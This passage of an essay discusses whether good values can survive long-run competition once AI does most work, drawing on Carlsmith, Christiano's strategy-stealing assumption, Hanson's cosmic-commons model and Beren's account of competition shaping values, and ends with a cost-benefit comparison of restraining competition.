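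Countries with large oil revenues are a rough comparison, because their governments can raise money without much help from their citizens. Saudi Arabia has used oil income to fund generous public services while giving its people little say in how it is governed. Norway, which had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, became rich from it and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. This suggests that institutions built while a government needs its people can outlast that need. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army, and the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when AI can do those jobs too.

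## Can good values compete, and how bad is it if they cannot?

If AI eventually does nearly all useful work, people will need some other way to influence the future, and ownership is the obvious one. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separated three things that usually go together today: labour, the values that direct it, and the things people value. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour but doesn't have to love the children. The parents' love directs the labour, and the children are what the parents value.

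Carlsmith expects AI to outcompete human workers at almost every job in the long run. He takes little comfort in the idea that people will always want human priests or poets, since the customers would still need money to pay them. But human values could still compete if AI systems earned money and fought wars on people's behalf, and left people to decide what to do with the proceeds.

For this to happen, developers would have to make AI serve its owners reliably without losing much performance. Carlsmith supposes they succeed and asks whether good values would still be a handicap in themselves.

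### Copying a rival's strategy

The selection version of the race argument predicts that competitors held back by a value will lose ground to those who don't hold it. The most direct objection is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. In Christiano's version, from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), any strategy that an AI with different values from ours could use to gain influence over the long-term future has an equivalent that would gain a similarly sized group of people about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that its holders can use it for whatever they later decide they want.

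The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy.

Suppose two charitable foundations start with equal fortunes that grow by 5 per cent a year. One gives away enough each year to reduce its growth to 4 per cent, and the other gives nothing. After 100 years, the giver has only 28 per cent of their combined wealth. The other foundation could now give away more than twice the total of what the giver has donated and what it still has. People whose values require spending resources may therefore be able to avoid losing ground by waiting to act on them.

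Short-term thinking may explain why selfish competitors have won so often. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, observes that most evolved creatures act on short-term impulses, so the kind ones help others now while the power-hungry gather power. But altruists who plan ahead can gather power too. He quotes an earlier essay in which Christiano argued that natural selection favours patience, because patient investors end up with most of the money and people who care about the future may have more children.

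Tomasik expects some altruism to survive for this reason, but only as a minority value. He doubts that altruists would gain much by looking further ahead than everyone else. Companies and rich people already plan strategically, and an egoist who expected to live for billions of years would be as patient as an altruist.

Waiting works only for goals that can still be achieved later. A foundation that wants to help people who are ill today gains nothing from a larger fortune in 100 years. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the programmer Wei Dai mentioned time pressure as one reason equal influence might not produce an equally good result. He also worried about owners' mistakes. An AI that defers to an owner who cannot follow a subtle strategy may lose to an AI that defers to nobody.

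Christiano replied that he meant an AI that acts on its owner's wish to gain influence and stay in control, without relying on the owner's ideas about how to do so. But he was concerned that people might hand their resources to an AI with other values because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal to work towards. Whether people with good values can keep up may depend partly on the tools researchers build for them.

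### A race that burns the prize

Copying a rival can preserve each side's share of a prize while destroying much of the prize. Carlsmith takes his main example of such a negative-sum contest from the economist Robin Hanson.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled places, so each place goes to whoever arrives first. The settlers want different things, and the expansion lasts long enough for those who can sustain the highest speed to dominate the frontier. Settlements at the edge grow rapidly, but so many of their probes are lost between stars that each settlement founds only one new settlement on average. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations.

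A simpler example shows why racers might regret this. Suppose two civilisations can reach 1,000 galaxies between them, and each wants to fill its share with happy people. At equal speed, each gets 500. If one of them burns a tenth of every galaxy it settles to travel faster, it can take 600, which leaves it with 540 galaxies' worth of resources and its rival with 400. If both burn a tenth, each settles 500 galaxies but has only 450 galaxies' worth of resources. Both still choose to burn, because a civilisation that held back while its rival burned would have only 400.

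This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both civilisations would gain from an enforceable agreement not to burn. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about contests like this one, because nobody wants the waste for its own sake and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

Hanson's own model gives less reason for optimism, because it works by selection. The settlers at the frontier are those who most want to be there, so they may not regard the burning as waste. Hanson acknowledged that he had not modelled property rights or other coordination between settlements, and that he had paid little attention to slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who might make better use of whatever the first wave left. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outlook of our distant descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

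### Rivals who only want to grow

Carlsmith calls agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible *locusts*. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would agree to stop burning galaxies, because it could turn the resources it saved into paperclips, but locusts would refuse because they want to burn the galaxies. For the same reason, locusts that enjoyed building weapons would have no interest in a disarmament treaty.

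Suppose locusts replace one of the two civilisations, and that matching their speed now means burning 30 per cent of each galaxy. If the other civilisation matches them, it settles 500 galaxies and has 350 galaxies' worth of resources left. If it goes slowly, it has 400, so it does better to let the locusts take the other 600. Copying the locusts stops being worthwhile once it means burning more than a fifth of each galaxy. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because the civilisation could copy its rival's strategy, but doing so would destroy too much of what it wants.

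Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he designed locusts to want what others would agree to avoid. Good values don't need to beat every imaginable rival, so the example matters only if something like locusts would actually appear. There may also be no single ranking of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

Carlsmith thinks competition could push existing values toward growth for its own sake. A company may seek growth to pay for medical research and slowly come to treat growth as the goal. If companies that make this shift gain a small advantage, they may spread, even though nobody set out to create companies like that.

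### Six more possible handicaps

Carlsmith lists other ways in which good values might put their holders at a disadvantage. Each would matter only under certain conditions:

- *Moral constraints.* Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. This is a handicap only if cheating still pays after counting retaliation and lost trust, and if the rivals have no similar scruples.
- *Harm done by the winning strategy.* The most effective strategy might involve exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent would count as a loss. Such a strategy would have to beat every kinder one by a wide margin. The success of liberal democracies suggests that it might not, but Carlsmith considers a century of evidence too little, given how many political systems nobody has tried.
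- *Something fragile to protect.* People who care about biological humans have to keep them safe. The direct expense might be tiny for a civilisation that owned billions of stars. The handicap would be serious if a rival could threaten Earth and demand a large share of everything else in return.
- *Less care about value drift.* An agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can save the expense of checking them. This matters only if the checks are expensive. Assadi suggests that AI systems could preserve complex goals indefinitely with digital error correction, and could return to an earlier version of themselves if their goals changed.
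- *Easier persuasion.* Some values may spread more easily than others through argument or propaganda. Good values would have to be the harder ones to spread, and their holders would have to lack a good defence, such as AI advisers that recognise manipulation.
- *Less reflection.* Agents who never ask whether they are doing wrong can act sooner. The time they gain has to be worth more than the mistakes they make.

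The last of these depends heavily on how close the rivals are. A civilisation alone in its part of the universe could think for 1,000 years before launching its first probes and lose almost nothing, but if it had a fast-moving neighbour ten light years away, it might find every nearby star taken after the same wait. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought a hurried race to launch probes was one of the more serious ways strategy-stealing could fail.

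The same commenter mentioned *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could set it off, those with good values could control 99 per cent of all resources and still lose everything.

### Could good values defend what they have?

The commenter nevertheless thought Carlsmith had exaggerated the danger from locusts, and put the chance that space favours defence at about 80 per cent. If it does, a civilisation could hold what it had settled with few resources, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith said in the talk that he was surprised by how confident people were about wars in space.

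The 20 per cent estimate assumes that locusts take almost nothing when defence works. But defence protects only the galaxies a civilisation has already settled, and in the example the locusts reach 600 of the 1,000 first. If the other civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of holding its 400, it keeps 320 on average, which is 36 per cent fewer than the 500 it would have had against a restrained rival.

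How much locusts could take without a fight depends on how much faster they travel than their rivals. Suppose two civilisations set out at the same time from stars ten light years apart, and one travels 1 per cent faster. In the direction that leads past the slower civilisation's star, the faster one starts ten light years behind and catches up after about 1,000 light years. Unless the slower civilisation can block the way, its rival takes everything beyond that point. Because the universe is expanding, nobody could reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away. To stay ahead over that distance, the slower civilisation would need a speed within about one part in 1.6 billion of its rival's.

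The difference could be that small, because instructions to build happy communities after the expansion would take up very little of a probe's memory. A patient civilisation could also burn resources early, when a little extra speed decides who gets millions of galaxies, and stop when few galaxies remain unclaimed. Locusts would then have an advantage only where going faster destroyed more than it gained.

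Selection among settlers also takes many generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's settlers make short journeys, so evolutionary pressure has many generations to act on. If each probe instead crosses a vast distance before copying itself, there are few generations, and faster types have less opportunity to displace the rest.

### What would survive

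Even if good values lose, the premise of *serious net loss* requires that the winners' world be much worse than the alternative. Assadi doesn't assume that an evolutionary future would be bad, noting that the present world is largely a product of evolution and contains many good things. But what helps something spread is different from what makes it good, so it would be strange if the two always coincided. If the best possible future is many times better than a good one, even a fairly pleasant competitive future could be an enormous loss.

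Competition may also have created many of the things people fear it will destroy. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. No single species has taken over, because when one becomes common, others gain more by evolving ways to beat it. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*.

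Cooperation is a strong competitive strategy too, because a group can defeat people who fight alone. In Beren's account, affection helps animals to cooperate, anger punishes those who cheat, and play helps them to learn. Human societies then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and honour. A large population of competing AI systems might develop something similar, but only under conditions that AI could break:

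| What helped human values to develop | How AI might change it |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | One system could become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Systems that each want only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, have less to offer each other |
| Separate individuals who remember one another | Systems could merge instead of trading |
| The possibility of cheating | Systems could read one another's minds, so they would have less use for trust or honour |
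| Limited ability to calculate | Systems could work out exactly when betrayal pays |

The last condition matters because one reason people follow rules such as "do not steal" is that they cannot tell which thefts would go unnoticed. An AI that could tell might still cooperate nearly all the time, but it would have no attachment to the rule.

When the talk appeared on LessWrong as *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, several commenters disputed the claim that cooperation leads to goodness. One compared cooperating for advantage to using an appointment calendar, which people drop when someone shows them a better one. On this view, an ally who would betray you as soon as it benefited them is not a friend. Another said that companies keep agreements and care about their reputations, but that a world of only companies would be dead. A third pointed out that human cooperation has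 done little for other species. In a reply that appears to be his, Beren agreed that competition does not always produce goodness, but maintained that it can and that it did in human evolution. He also accepted that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans.

His argument is good evidence against the idea that competition must end in a world of identical replicators. It is weaker evidence about any particular value, because values differ in how much they help a competitor win. Intelligence would probably survive, since even such replicators would have to build spaceships and outwit their rivals. Cooperation between powerful agents probably would too. Kindness to the powerless is the least likely to survive, because the powerless can offer little in return. Tomasik expects it to fade if competition ever again pushes most beings to the edge of survival.

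Consciousness could make the biggest difference. Carlsmith suggests that any mind that can reflect on itself and its surroundings might be conscious, in which case a competitive world could be full of conscious beings. If consciousness uses resources without being necessary, competition might remove it, as in Bostrom's rich society without conscious beings. But its survival might not be good either, because conscious beings can suffer, and Tomasik thinks suffering may be an important part of learning quickly. Carlsmith compares a locust world to nature, which people already disagree about.

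A questioner at the talk suggested that AI companies would compete to give people what they want, as sellers in a market do. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to those who can pay. If the buyers were unconscious machines that wanted paperclips and staplers, they could trade to their mutual advantage without benefiting any conscious being.

### The price of preventing it

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned. The possible measures, which he finds frightening, include bans on creating certain kinds of minds, and limits on reproduction, technological progress, military power and the settlement of space. He compares them to Cronus eating his children to keep them from overthrowing him. People might need some of these controls anyway, to stop sadists or to keep anyone from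 using a technology that could destroy everything.

A world government strong enough to stop the competition could also become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state would be unusually stable because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere. Assadi also cites Hanson's concern that a world government without competitors might decay, as companies, legal systems and software tend to do. Some of the technologies that could let humanity choose its future, such as AI with unchanging goals and treatments that stop leaders from aging, could also make a bad choice permanent.

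The attempt might also fail. Assadi measures how tractable value erosion is by how much people's best effort would reduce its probability, compared with doing nothing. If effort could lower the chance from 50 to 45 per cent, the tractability would be five percentage points. He suspects the figure is low, because anyone who thinks competition has shaped history more than leaders have should also doubt their own power to change its course. Competition would also continue inside a world government, among officials and ideas. And a civilisation that had restrained itself could lose to aliens that had not, though Carlsmith guesses there are none close enough to matter.

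Ending competition would not guarantee a good future either. Tomasik is more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but he points out that people might run simulations of evolution that recreate the suffering of wild animals on a far larger scale.

To show that people should try to restrain competition, one must compare letting it continue with making the attempt, including the ways the attempt could go wrong. Those who warn about value erosion usually compare a competitive future with the best future people could choose. Suppose an attempt at restraint has a chance *s* of producing a well-governed future and a chance *t* of producing a tyranny, and otherwise changes nothing. If *C* is the value of the competitive future, *G* the value of the well-governed one and *T* the value of the tyranny, the attempt is worth making if *s*(*G* − *C*) is greater than *t*(*C* − *T*).

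The table applies this to two policies, using invented probabilities. A well-governed future is worth 100, and a future worth 0 is no better than an empty universe. The last two columns give the value of *C* below which each policy is worth trying.

| Policy | Chance of success | Chance of tyranny | Limit if a tyranny is worth 0 | Limit if a tyranny is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World government with broad powers | 40% | 30% | 57 | 14 |
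| Ban on locust-like AI only | 30% | 5% | 86 | 71 |

If a tyranny would be as bad as a well-governed future would be good, a world government is worth the risk only when we expect competition to destroy at least 86 per cent of the future's potential value. The narrower ban is less likely to work, but it makes sense even if competition would destroy only about 30 per cent of that value. To enforce the ban, though, inspectors would need to be able to tell what an AI system really values.
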